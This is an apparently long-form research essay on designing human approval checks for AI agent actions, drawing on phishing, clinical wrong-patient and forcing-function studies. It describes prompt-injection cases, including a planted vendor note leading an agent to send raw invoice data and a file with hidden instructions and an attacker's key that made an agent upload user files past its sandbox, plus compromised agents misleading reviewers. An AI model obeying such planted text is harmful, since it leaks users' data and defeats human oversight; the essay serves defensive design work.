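> How many files should this command delete?
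> One / 2 to 100 / More than 100 / I'm not sure

The next screen could then show the difference:

> You expected one file. This command would delete 48,212 files, including your Documents folder.
> Cancel / Delete 48,212 files

The software needs to work out an action's effect without causing permanent harm. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. This lets the software run the command first and ask the user before the changes become permanent. It protects files but not secrets, because nobody can take back a password that a script has sent to an attacker.

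Many developers won't know how many files a cleanup should remove, and a cleanup can remove the expected number but still delete the wrong files. A question about location may be easier to answer: "Should this command change anything outside the project folder?" Zhong and colleagues found harm outside the project in 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks they analyzed. The question would not catch the rest, and sometimes the correct answer is yes, since package managers often write to shared folders.

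### When the reviewer does not know the answer

A reviewer who doesn't know the answer to an intent check will guess or look it up. With four equally likely choices, a random guess matches the agent's value a quarter of the time, whether or not the action is harmful. The other three quarters of guesses don't match, which causes false alarms when the action is legitimate. Real guesses will probably be less random, because people tend to choose whatever sounds normal, and attackers try to make their requests sound normal.

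"I'm not sure" should therefore be an ordinary answer that carries no penalty. When a reviewer chooses it, the check should send them to a source that the agent can't edit, such as the original instruction or a supplier list, or to a colleague who knows. It should not reveal the agent's value and ask the reviewer to confirm it, because that turns the check back into a conventional prompt.

A team can find bad questions by counting mismatches on legitimate actions. If reviewers often give wrong answers about payments that later prove correct, the question probably asks for something they don't know. Reviewers will also learn to click past the mismatch screen, because most mismatches they see will be their own mistakes.

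### Retyped names and matched numbers

Some products already require more than a click for dangerous actions. GitHub makes people type a repository's name before deleting it, according to tianpan.co's *the are you sure confirmation step your users learned to click through* (2026). The post argues that this works because the habit of clicking "confirm" doesn't help people type a name. That is plausible, but the post offers no measurements. Smashing Magazine's *Using Friction As A Feature In Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023) shows a weaker version in which the user types "delete account". The phrase is the same every time, so typing it can become a habit, and it doesn't identify the account being deleted.

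Having to type a repository's name before deleting it can catch someone who has opened the wrong repository and types the name of the one they meant. But if the name is on the screen, they can copy it without noticing the mistake. Someone deleting their own repository also knows which one they meant to delete, whereas a person reviewing an agent's action may be seeing the name for the first time.

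Number matching solves a different problem. Some services ask users to approve logins through a phone notification, and an attacker who has stolen a password can send notifications until the user accepts one. With number matching, the login screen shows a short number that the user must enter on the phone. Someone who did not start the login has no number to enter, so they can't approve it by reflex.

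Entering the number shows that the person approving can see the login screen, but not that they understand what they are approving. Similarly, a reviewer who copied a number from an agent's approval prompt would prove only that they had the prompt in front of them. That could help someone running several agents avoid approving the wrong agent's request, but it wouldn't draw their attention to details such as the recipient or amount.

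### No published results yet for agent approvals

There appear to be no published experimental results on whether an attention-forcing task reduces unsafe approvals of agent actions. Sabri's *Stop Pressing 1*, presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes the closest project, which compares an ordinary confirmation with two tasks. In one, the reviewer types a prediction of what the agent is about to do before approving the action. In the other, the reviewer answers questions that the agent generates.

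Sabri plants several kinds of misbehavior, including hidden changes to an action's details, omitted side effects and misleading summaries. The study records how often people catch the misbehavior and how often they flag clean requests, so it could provide approval rates for both unsafe and legitimate actions. It also tests whether a compromised agent can use its own questions to mislead the reviewer. The pilot takes place in high school computer science classes. The abstracts describe the design but report no results.

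Typing a prediction falls short of an intent check, because a student who reads "Send report.csv to the auditor" can correctly predict that the agent will do this without considering whether it should. The task will be more informative if students have to predict something the agent's description leaves out.

Li and colleagues tested interruptions, but not attention-forcing tasks. Among participants who saw a disclaimer at the beginning, 8.6% noticed something wrong. The share was 20.0% among those who saw a reminder beside every response, and 25.0% among those who had to acknowledge an alert when the agent's output was suspicious. The paper reports about 100 people per group in its methods but 183, 60 and 60 in its results, so these differences call for caution.

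The alert seemed to help most when the output was easy to check. Compared with the disclaimer, it raised the share of people who noticed a problem from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in a travel booking task. If that pattern holds, interrupting people helps only a little unless the prompt also makes the decisive detail easy to check.

*Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026) describes more encouraging results from an experiment on Duolingo's online English test, where trained proctors review recordings that an AI system has flagged for possible cheating. The researchers attached fabricated alerts to honest sessions, and proctors rejected only 50% of these alerts. After new guidelines required proctors to find independent evidence in the video before upholding an alert, they rejected 71%. Their rejection rate for genuine alerts also rose, from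 9% to 13%.

Requiring proctors to find a specific piece of evidence seems to have made them more discerning, even though the software stayed the same. But the researchers ran the two versions one after the other instead of randomly assigning proctors to them, so something else may have changed in between. The proctors also had a recording to examine, which a reviewer facing a one-line command doesn't have.

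## Adjust the check to the reviewer's motives and expertise

The Duolingo proctors had training and a clear duty to check, while people in the phishing experiments were just trying to get through an inbox. Someone who approves an agent's actions could resemble either group, so an attention-forcing task that halved successful phishing may have a larger or smaller effect on agent approvals.

### How a reviewer differs from a phishing victim

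| | Phishing victim | Reviewer of agent actions |
|---|---|---|
| Is checking their job? | No, they want to read an email or reach a website | Formally yes, but many are busy with other work |
| What do they gain by approving? | Often little, and they can ignore the email | The agent gets on with their task |
| Whom do they trust? | The company that the attacker imitates | An agent that is usually right |
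| Do they know the right answer? | Only if they know the company's real address | Often for the purpose of an action, less often for its technical effects |
| Who bears the harm? | The victim, their employer or both | Often an employer, a client or a stranger |

No experiment has varied these five conditions among reviewers of agent actions, so the predictions below are inferences, even where a study supports part of the reasoning.

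A reviewer whose job is to check should be more alert than someone opening an email. Friction would then add less, because the inspection tasks worked partly by making people more suspicious. But this applies mainly to people who only review. A developer whose agent stops to ask about a command is thinking about the software, so friction may help about as much as it helped the phishing participants.

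Reviewers also have more to gain by approving. Anthropic reports that people at its business customers who use automatic review complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), though they chose that mode and may have been more productive already. Still, a reviewer who expects to save time has a reason to rush through a task or turn off the prompts, which should make friction less effective. The same motive should keep the legitimate approval rate high.

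A reviewer's trust in the agent could make a check more or less effective. Reviewers who trust the agent are less likely to look, so a task that makes them look could help them more. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) offers some support for this. In one experiment, people who rated their trust in an AI assistant above 8 out of 10 had to wait 10 seconds between seeing its recommendation and making a decision. The pause reduced inappropriate reliance on the AI and made final decisions more accurate. People with low trust did not have to wait, so the experiment can't show whether they would have benefited less. But trust may also lead a reviewer who sees a mismatch to assume that the agent is right.

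Friction should help most when the reviewer knows the right answer. It should therefore help the person who set the task more than someone who has never seen a company's real web address, though the person who set the task has no such advantage on questions about technical effects.

Reviewers have less reason to take a task seriously when the harm from a mistake falls on someone else. Attention-forcing checks should therefore be less effective for these reviewers, unless they expect to be held accountable for the result.

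### Identity checks in hospitals

Hospitals provide the closest field evidence on trained people who are responsible for their decisions. Clinicians order drugs and tests through software and occasionally place an order in the wrong patient's record, but few report it. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, voluntary reports had suggested about nine wrong-patient orders a year at an average hospital.

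In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) found far more wrong-patient orders by searching the ordering records for a pattern called retract-and-reorder. A clinician places an order, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. The researchers investigated 223 such events and confirmed that 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. They estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009.

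The researchers then ran a randomized trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. The control group ordered as usual. A second group saw the patient's name, sex and age, and had to click once to confirm the patient's identity. A third group had to enter the patient's initials, sex and age before they could open the order screen.

Compared with the control group, the click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% interval 2% to 28%), while re-entry reduced them by 41% (29% to 50%). The difference between the two checks is unlikely to be due to chance. Asking clinicians to supply the patient's identity worked better than asking them to confirm it, which fits the phishing results. But re-entry also took more time and effort than a click, so the trial doesn't show how much of the advantage came from checking the clinician's intention.

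Other hospitals tried related checks. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a re-entry check at a Bronx hospital, where clinicians typed the patient's initials and year of birth. Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, studied a dialog that made clinicians in five emergency departments wait 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, compared emergency department orders placed with and without the patient's photograph on the screen.

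| Study | Check | Comparison | Fall in retract-and-reorder events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelman and colleagues | One click | Randomized | 16% (odds) |
| Adelman and colleagues | Re-entry of initials, sex and age | Randomized | 41% (odds) |
| Bronx emergency department | Re-entry of initials and birth year | Before and after | 35% |
| Green and colleagues | Confirmation after a 2.5-second delay | Before and after, with inpatients as a parallel control | 30% at first, 24.8% after two years |
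| Salmasian and colleagues | Photograph, no extra step | With and without a photograph, not randomized | 28% (odds), or 43% after adjustment |

The Bronx result is the least certain. Near misses fell from 6.125 to 4 a week over an eight-week pilot, which is about 32 events instead of the 49 expected at the earlier rate. Counts this small could fall substantially by chance. Still, clinicians told the researchers that they often realized they had the wrong patient before typing anything. Similarly, many people in the phishing experiment who had to retype an address reported the email without finishing the task.

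The study by Green and colleagues lasted much longer than the experiments on software dialogs. Most of the reduction remained after two years, which is encouraging given concerns about habituation. Other changes at the hospitals could have contributed, and the dialog also asked clinicians to confirm the patient, so the reduction can't all be attributed to the delay. Clinicians looked at the dialog for an average of 4.2 seconds, well over the minimum, which suggests that many did not simply wait for the button.

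The dialog added only 2.1 minutes to an average shift, according to NEJM Journal Watch. But only about 2 in 1,000 orders were for the wrong patient beforehand, so preventing one such error took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, or nearly 1,300 dialogs at 4.2 seconds each.

#### Photographs and clearer names

A photograph lets clinicians recognize, without typing or waiting, that the face on the screen doesn't belong to the patient they have in mind. Salmasian and colleagues did not assign photographs at random, however, and patients who needed the most urgent care were less likely to have a photograph, so the result could partly reflect differences between patients.

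A later trial avoided this problem. Its registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2018), describes a plan to randomly assign clinicians to see no photograph, a photograph at the top of the screen, one in a pop-up alert, or both. AHRQ's *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety* reports that all three ways of showing photographs reduced wrong-patient orders. The pop-up, which clinicians had to click to continue, worked no better than the photograph at the top of the screen, and adding it to that photograph brought no significant further improvement. Adelman, who led the trial, thinks the extra interruption is probably not worth the alert fatigue.

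The trial suggests making the decisive detail easy to recognize before asking reviewers for extra effort, though it can't show that typing is unnecessary because it did not compare photographs with re-entry. Distinctive names can help in the same way. Clinicians in one intensive care unit confused newborns with similar temporary names, such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". Adding the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson", reduced the odds of a near miss by 36% in a before-and-after study that Columbia University describes.

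Agents confuse similar names too, as in the "cancel my job" incident. Putting the owner's name in every job's title might have prevented that mistake, or at least made it easier for a reviewer to notice.

### Why a wrong-patient slip resembles only some bad approvals

A clinician who places an order for the wrong patient usually has the right patient and treatment in mind and only gets the target wrong. Asking for the patient's initials works because the clinician already knows the answer and nobody is trying to deceive them. The hospital results are most likely to carry over to similar mistakes by agents, such as canceling the wrong job or emailing the wrong colleague.

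They are less relevant to the invoice case, where the recipient is correct and the auditor's initials would match. An identity check also wouldn't help a reviewer who approves "python3 setup.py" without understanding the script, or one who makes the same mistake as the agent about what needs deleting.

Even in hospitals, choosing the wrong patient is only one kind of ordering error. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) examined a year of orders that clinicians had cancelled within 30 minutes. The clinician reordered for a different patient in 11,537 cases, and for the same patient with a changed detail, such as the dose or frequency, in 112,114 cases. Asking for the patient's initials would not help with this second group.

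Reviewers also have to catch the agent's mistakes rather than their own. A clinician who selected the wrong patient can remember whom they meant to select, but a reviewer may have to work out what the agent's tool call was for before they can notice anything wrong.

Retract-and-reorder also misses any mistake that clinicians don't notice and correct within minutes. A check might mostly speed up corrections that clinicians would have made anyway, and do less for those who would never have noticed their mistakes. The problem would be worse with agents, because a reviewer deceived by planted instructions has no reason to undo the action. A team could still search its logs for actions that a reviewer approved, quickly reversed and then approved again with a different target. That would reveal slips with little effort, but the team would need seeded actions to find the mistakes that reviewers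 never notice.

### Practitioners under time pressure

Like clinicians, software practitioners can know what a check is for and still hurry through it. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners before their survey. One was concerned about permissions at first, but said the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring." Another often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something." A third, describing a three-hour deadline, said "I'm not going to read anything" and planned to test the result and ship it if it worked.

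Most practitioners gave some requests more attention than others. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Some interviewees paid less attention inside a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach. This is a reasonable use of limited attention if harmful requests look dangerous, but these reviewers are most likely to miss a harmful request that looks routine, such as sending report.csv to the auditor. An attention-forcing task can probably help most in these cases, because nothing else on the screen would make an experienced person slow down.

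Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. If a system learned to stop asking from approvals given during a rushed afternoon, it would keep skipping the check even when the reviewer had time to do it properly.

Practitioners may also overestimate how well they understand their agents. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but almost half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none.

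### Does expertise protect against reflex?

Experts can judge a request better once they look at it, but their experience also gives them more reasons to think they don't need to look.

In the hospital data, more medical training did little to keep doctors from clicking the wrong name in a list. Salmasian and colleagues found that doctors still in training had 5% higher odds of a retract-and-reorder event than attending physicians, with an interval from 2% lower to 13% higher.

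New users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent somewhat more often, so they may be replacing approval of each step with supervision of the whole task. This can work well for mistakes that they can undo, but interrupting the agent after it has sent a file outside the company is too late.

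A reviewer who is careful with code isn't necessarily careful with agent actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among the developers who checked most or all of their agent's code with care, 61% still often let some kind of action through without looking at it closely. Code review can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

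Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who were not. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also give their agents more freedom, so this doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. But it casts doubt on whether a training course about past incidents would be enough to make reviewers careful.

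Experts also develop shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers concluded that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. This shortcut is fast and often right, but testing the code won't reveal whether the agent uploaded a confidential file while writing it.

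Beginners have the opposite problem. They may read every word and still not know what a command does.

The question should therefore match what the reviewer knows. An expert can quickly answer "Should this change the test database or the live one?", and the answer varies enough between tasks that they can't reply by habit. Asking an expert what a familiar command does would waste their time. A beginner may need the prompt to explain the two databases first, or may need someone else to make the decision. Experts should not be exempted from the check entirely unless a seeded test shows that they catch more harmful actions than other reviewers.

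### What accountability changes

People seem to want more control when they are responsible for the result. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who accepted less autonomy from AI on work they were accountable for. Salerno and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, 30.8% of whom said they were more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects. A bad approval on a personal project would mostly damage their own files, so having to answer to an employer may make people more careful than bearing the loss themselves. Another possible explanation is that workplace systems hold more valuable data.

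Reviewers can want control without examining each request. Clinicians carry heavy responsibility for their patients, but at the hospitals that Adelman and colleagues studied, about one in six clinicians placed an order for the wrong patient within a year. More blame is unlikely to prevent slips that people don't notice making, but it could reduce deliberate carelessness. In the experiment by Busse and colleagues, the threat of losing a small bonus reduced wrong approvals.

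Reviewers are accountable for speed as well. A developer who misses a deadline hears about it that day, but may never hear about a bad approval. An organization that wants careful reviews has to allow time for them. Otherwise, an attention-forcing task will mainly give reviewers a reason to work around it.

Responsible professionals find ways around checks. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes staff who got past a barcode system by scanning a copy of a patient's wristband away from the bedside. US guidance once recommended that hospitals let clinicians open only one patient record at a time. Some clinicians got around this limit by using colleagues' logins or giving orders verbally. Later studies, including a randomized trial, found that the limit did not reduce wrong-patient errors, and the updated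 guidance dropped it.

A team that introduces a task for agent approvals should watch for similar workarounds, such as shared accounts, broad exemptions or a script that fills in the answers. It should ask reviewers about them without threatening punishment, since people who fear blame will hide them. If managers intend to hold reviewers responsible for bad approvals, they need a record of exactly what each prompt showed. Without one, they could blame a reviewer for missing a blind-copied recipient who never appeared on the screen.

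## Ask for a judgement before showing the AI's proposal

People who see an AI's recommendation before forming their own view tend to anchor on it. A cognitive forcing function tries to prevent this with a step that makes people think before they accept the AI's suggestion. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs give doctors a chance to catch a hasty conclusion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted it to AI advice in three ways. Applied to an agent that wants to pay an invoice, they might look like this:

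- Answer first: the reviewer decides whom to pay and how much, then sees the agent's proposal and can change their answer.
- Wait: the reviewer sees the invoice for 30 seconds before the agent's proposal appears.
- Ask for advice: the reviewer sees the invoice and has to click to find out what the agent proposes.

A cognitive forcing function is meant to make the person think about the whole decision, while an intent check covers only one detail. With a cognitive forcing function, the person, not software, usually compares their answer with the AI's. An intent check that hides the agent's value until the person answers applies the same answer-first approach to a single detail.

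### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor, each from a list of about 10 options. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity of each. In a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognize the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

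The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, who answered 12 scored questions with each design they used. Each design either provided no AI, showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately (in some cases with a statement of the AI's confidence), or used one of the three forcing functions.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
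| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | does not apply | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing functions cut acceptance of the AI's wrong choices by 16 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Overall performance hardly changed, probably because the forcing functions also led people to reject some good advice. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 67% of the time with a forcing function. People got slightly better at telling good advice from bad (d′ rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5). Because the AI was wrong in a quarter of the questions, the gains from rejecting bad advice roughly offset the losses from rejecting good advice. If wrong advice were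 rarer, the losses would outweigh the gains.

The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to waiting. It doesn't support greying out an approve button either, because people who had to wait could study the meal before the suggestion appeared, whereas a greyed-out button leaves the agent's proposal in full view. The experiment's 30-second wait would also add up to 50 minutes a day for someone who gets 100 prompts a day.

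### People did best with the designs they liked least

When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This finding is a correlation, and the average ratings were close. When people rated how much they would like to use the system frequently on a five-point scale, they gave the forcing functions an average of 3.62 and the designs that showed the suggestion immediately 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. They did find the forcing functions significantly more complex. A team that chooses an approval check by asking reviewers which one they prefer may therefore choose a less effective one.

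Buçinca and colleagues also looked at need for cognition. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* defines this as a stable personality trait that reflects how willing someone is to do demanding mental work when they don't have to. The researchers split participants at the median score and looked at the questions the AI got wrong:

| | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
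|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient and best replacement | rose from 2% to 11% | rose from 3% to 6% |
| Right ingredient to remove | rose from 8% to 29% | rose from 9% to 26% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | fell from 77% to 57% | fell from 50% to 37% |

The paper concludes that forcing functions mainly help people who enjoy effortful thinking. Only their complete answers improved significantly, and only they became significantly less likely to follow the AI's wrong choice. But both halves of the participants got much better at finding the right ingredient. That may be closer to a reviewer's job, since a reviewer has to notice that a proposal is wrong but not devise the best alternative. The paper also tested each half separately, so its results don't establish that one benefited more than the other.

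People with a high need for cognition liked and trusted the forcing functions less than the simpler designs, while the others rated both about the same. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people with a lower need for cognition might accept and benefit from stricter versions.

### Later experiments disagree

The best support for answering first comes from *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers. The trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, either before or after seeing an AI's recommendation. When the recommendation was misleading, those who had answered first were more accurate and less likely to repeat the AI's answer. Those who saw the misleading advice first did worse than trainees who had no AI. Good advice seemed to help in either order, so answering first didn't appear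 to make people ignore the AI when it was right.

The paper suggests that an initial answer gives people something to compare the recommendation with, which is also how an intent check should work. But the paper also mentions other possible explanations, such as commitment to the first answer. A reviewer who stubbornly sticks to a first answer will reject good proposals along with bad ones.

In a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that came from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition, according to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). This doesn't directly contradict the meal experiment, because this one aimed to reduce bias, not to help people find an objectively correct answer. But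 it is a reason not to assume that a forcing function will work in a new setting, especially where the right answer is a matter of judgment.

Changing how the AI words its advice may do more in such cases. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased. Similarly, an approval prompt can state what a file contains without adding that it is safe to send.

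Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a different kind of forcing, in which people had to write a reply to a warning before continuing. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them, for example by praising a hotel that was more expensive and lower rated than the alternative. A separate program warned some participants when it detected manipulation. Without any intervention, people went along with 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions. A warning they could dismiss reduced this to 53.7%. When they had to reply to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two.

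The experiment averaged only 30 people per group, so it can't rule out a modest benefit or harm from the written reply. Participants also wrote the reply after reading the chatbot's suggestion, so the result provides little evidence about answering beforehand. But it suggests that making people type something doesn't guarantee that they will decide better, as the dragging task already showed for phishing.

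### Explanations help when they make checking cheap

Forcing functions rest on the assumption that people won't think hard about an AI's advice unless something makes them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of each option against its benefit. Someone given an AI's answer can do the task alone, check the answer or accept it. Accepting takes the least effort, so people often do that unless checking is easy or a mistake would be serious.

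This could explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong answers. In one, people estimated the calories in a meal from a photograph, and the AI explained its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list took about as much work as estimating the calories from scratch.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument in five studies with a total of 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, explanations reduced this overreliance, because checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced it further. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money.

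The argument applies well to shell commands, although not every agent action has an answer that anyone can verify, as a maze does. A paragraph explaining each part of a long command may take as long to check as the command itself, while a list of the files it would delete takes seconds. If reviewers approve by reflex because checking is too much work, the list could help them more than a forcing function would.

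*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) compared the two approaches more directly. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one that left some of the reasoning to them. People were least likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had a full explanation and most likely when they had none. An approval prompt should therefore not withhold useful facts from the final screen just to make the reviewer work them out.

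### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on plans, in which many AI systems list the steps they intend to take before or alongside their work. This task is closer to agent approvals because a person reviewing a plan has to decide whether the AI has understood the request and chosen a sensible approach, much as a person reviewing an agent's action does.

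In the main experiment, 214 participants each reviewed AI work on five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, they saw a plan and a finished draft based on it. Three of the plans had a deliberate fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps. The draft repeated any fault in the plan.

Participants first rated how ready the work was to use. They then went through one of four versions of the next screen:

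- No question (60 people): they clicked "Proceed".
- Assumptions (45 people): they chose a step in the plan and said what the AI had taken for granted there, either by picking from a list or by writing their own answer.
- What if (50 people): they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- Both (59 people): they answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.

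The questions had no right or wrong answers, so none of them could work as an intent check. Afterwards, participants rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted participants who accepted faulty work as overreliant and those who rejected faultless work as underreliant.

Overreliance was lowest in the group asked the assumptions question and highest in the what-if group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). Neither group differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed". The paper concludes that the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing overreliance, but the experiment is better evidence that it beats the what-if question than that it beats having no question. Underreliance did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

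In the main results, feedback was most accurate with the assumptions question, but in an analysis that adjusted for differences among people and tasks, it was least accurate with that question, at 33%, compared with 52% for no question and 58% for the what-if question. The adjusted analysis may have accidentally swapped right and wrong answers, because it also shows people doing better on the faulty tasks, whereas the main results show them doing worse. If so, the adjusted accuracy would be 67% with the assumptions question and 48% with no question. Even then, this difference is significant in one of the paper's tests but not in another.

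People who were asked the assumptions question changed their rating of the work more often than people who only clicked "Proceed", though this difference was no longer significant after adjustment. Participants also found this question less mentally demanding than the two questions together. They rated the combination most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance, which is another reason not to choose a check by its popularity.

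Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such questions might help. Some had concentrated on the draft and skipped the plan, and the questions led them to go back to the plan and the source material. One person who didn't know how to start checking a draft looked at a single step and realized that the AI had assumed it had information that wasn't in the source. Another said that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

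### When to let the reviewer answer first

Answering first suits decisions that a reviewer can make without the agent's help. For example, a reviewer who knows which company did the work can pick it from a supplier list before seeing whom the agent proposes to pay. A reviewer may also know who should have access to a folder or which customers should receive an email. These answers take a few seconds, and a difference from the agent's proposal suggests that one of the two is wrong.

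This approach works badly for long shell commands. Developers would have to write the command themselves first, which is the work they handed to the agent, and many couldn't do it. Many different commands can also be correct, so a difference between the developer's version and the agent's would reveal very little. Asking about the command's effect works better, as in the deletion example.

Reviewers could also give their judgement when they assign the agent its task. They know what they want at that point, and the agent hasn't yet read any text that an attacker may have planted. The approval prompt could later show their judgement beside the proposed action, without making them wait or type anything. This would work poorly in long tasks where the goal legitimately changes, because the old judgement would cause false alarms. No experiment has tested this approach with agents.

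The other two forcing functions need some adjustment. A prompt has to show the action, because nobody should approve an action they haven't seen. But it can show only the action and the relevant facts at first, and hide the agent's argument until the reviewer asks for it. A wait makes sense only if the reviewer has something useful to look at in the meantime, such as the original instruction.

An assumptions question fits best at the start of a task, when the agent presents its plan. One question there could affect dozens of later actions, and Claude Code users reject far more plans than individual commands. Ghosh and colleagues made sure every draft followed its plan, but a real agent may depart from the plan the reviewer approved. In the invoice case, the agent copies the raw rows only after reading the vendor's note, so a plan written beforehand could look sound. The reviewer would still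 need a check when the agent asks to send the file.

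## Decide which actions get a check

People in the phishing experiment took a median of 10 seconds to retype a domain. A check of that length takes 33 minutes a day if it appears 200 times, but 50 seconds if it appears 5 times. Checks also lead people to refuse some actions they should approve.

Suppose people have to complete an inspection task for each of 1,000 links, one of which is malicious. At the error rates that Lain and colleagues measured, the tasks would prevent about 0.4 attacks and make people refuse about 85 more legitimate links. For each prevented attack, people would refuse about 215 more legitimate links and, if the task were retyping, spend 7 hours on it.

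The true number of refusals may be lower, because the drop in legitimate links opened was not statistically significant. Lain and colleagues also point out that a company would exempt most familiar addresses. But even with a tenth as many refusals, the tasks would keep people from opening more than 20 legitimate links for every attack they stopped.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the time it takes plus the cost of the good actions it blocks:

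p × u × H > (1 − p) × g × D + T

- p is the share of actions that are harmful.
- u is the fall in the unsafe approval rate.
- H is the cost of one harmful action.
- g is the fall in the legitimate approval rate.
- D is the cost of denying one good action.
- T is the time the check takes.

It is easiest to measure all the costs in working time. Suppose the check takes 10 seconds, each good action denied costs 5 minutes, and the two approval rates fall as they did in the phishing experiment (u = 0.395 and g = 0.085). The table shows how much damage a harmful action must do before the check is worthwhile:

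| Share of actions that are harmful | Harm needed to justify the check |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 29 minutes of work |
| 1 in 100 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 250 hours |

If someone can restore a deleted file in 5 minutes, checking deletions isn't worth it even when 1 in 20 is wrong. A leak of customer data could easily take more than 25 hours of work to deal with, so checking files before they are sent outside the company may be worthwhile even if only 1 in 1,000 of these transfers is harmful.

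In this example, denying good actions accounts for about 70% of the time lost. Designers should therefore worry more about confusing questions than about a few extra seconds. If the check blocked no additional good actions, the threshold at 1 in 1,000 would fall from 25 hours to 7.

### Ways to leave fewer prompts

#### Sandboxes and undo

When an agent works inside a sandbox, the user doesn't have to approve every step. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code's sandbox, where commands can change files in the working folder but not outside it. Network traffic has to pass through a separate program, and the user must approve any new address before the program connects to it. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. At that rate, a reviewer who used to get 200 prompts a day would get 32, which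 would take about 5 minutes to check at 10 seconds each.

A sandbox doesn't protect against harm from actions it allows. In one attack that Anthropic describes, a file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key to Anthropic's servers. Claude Cowork has to reach those servers, so the sandbox let the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account. An approval prompt that showed only the destination would also have looked fine.

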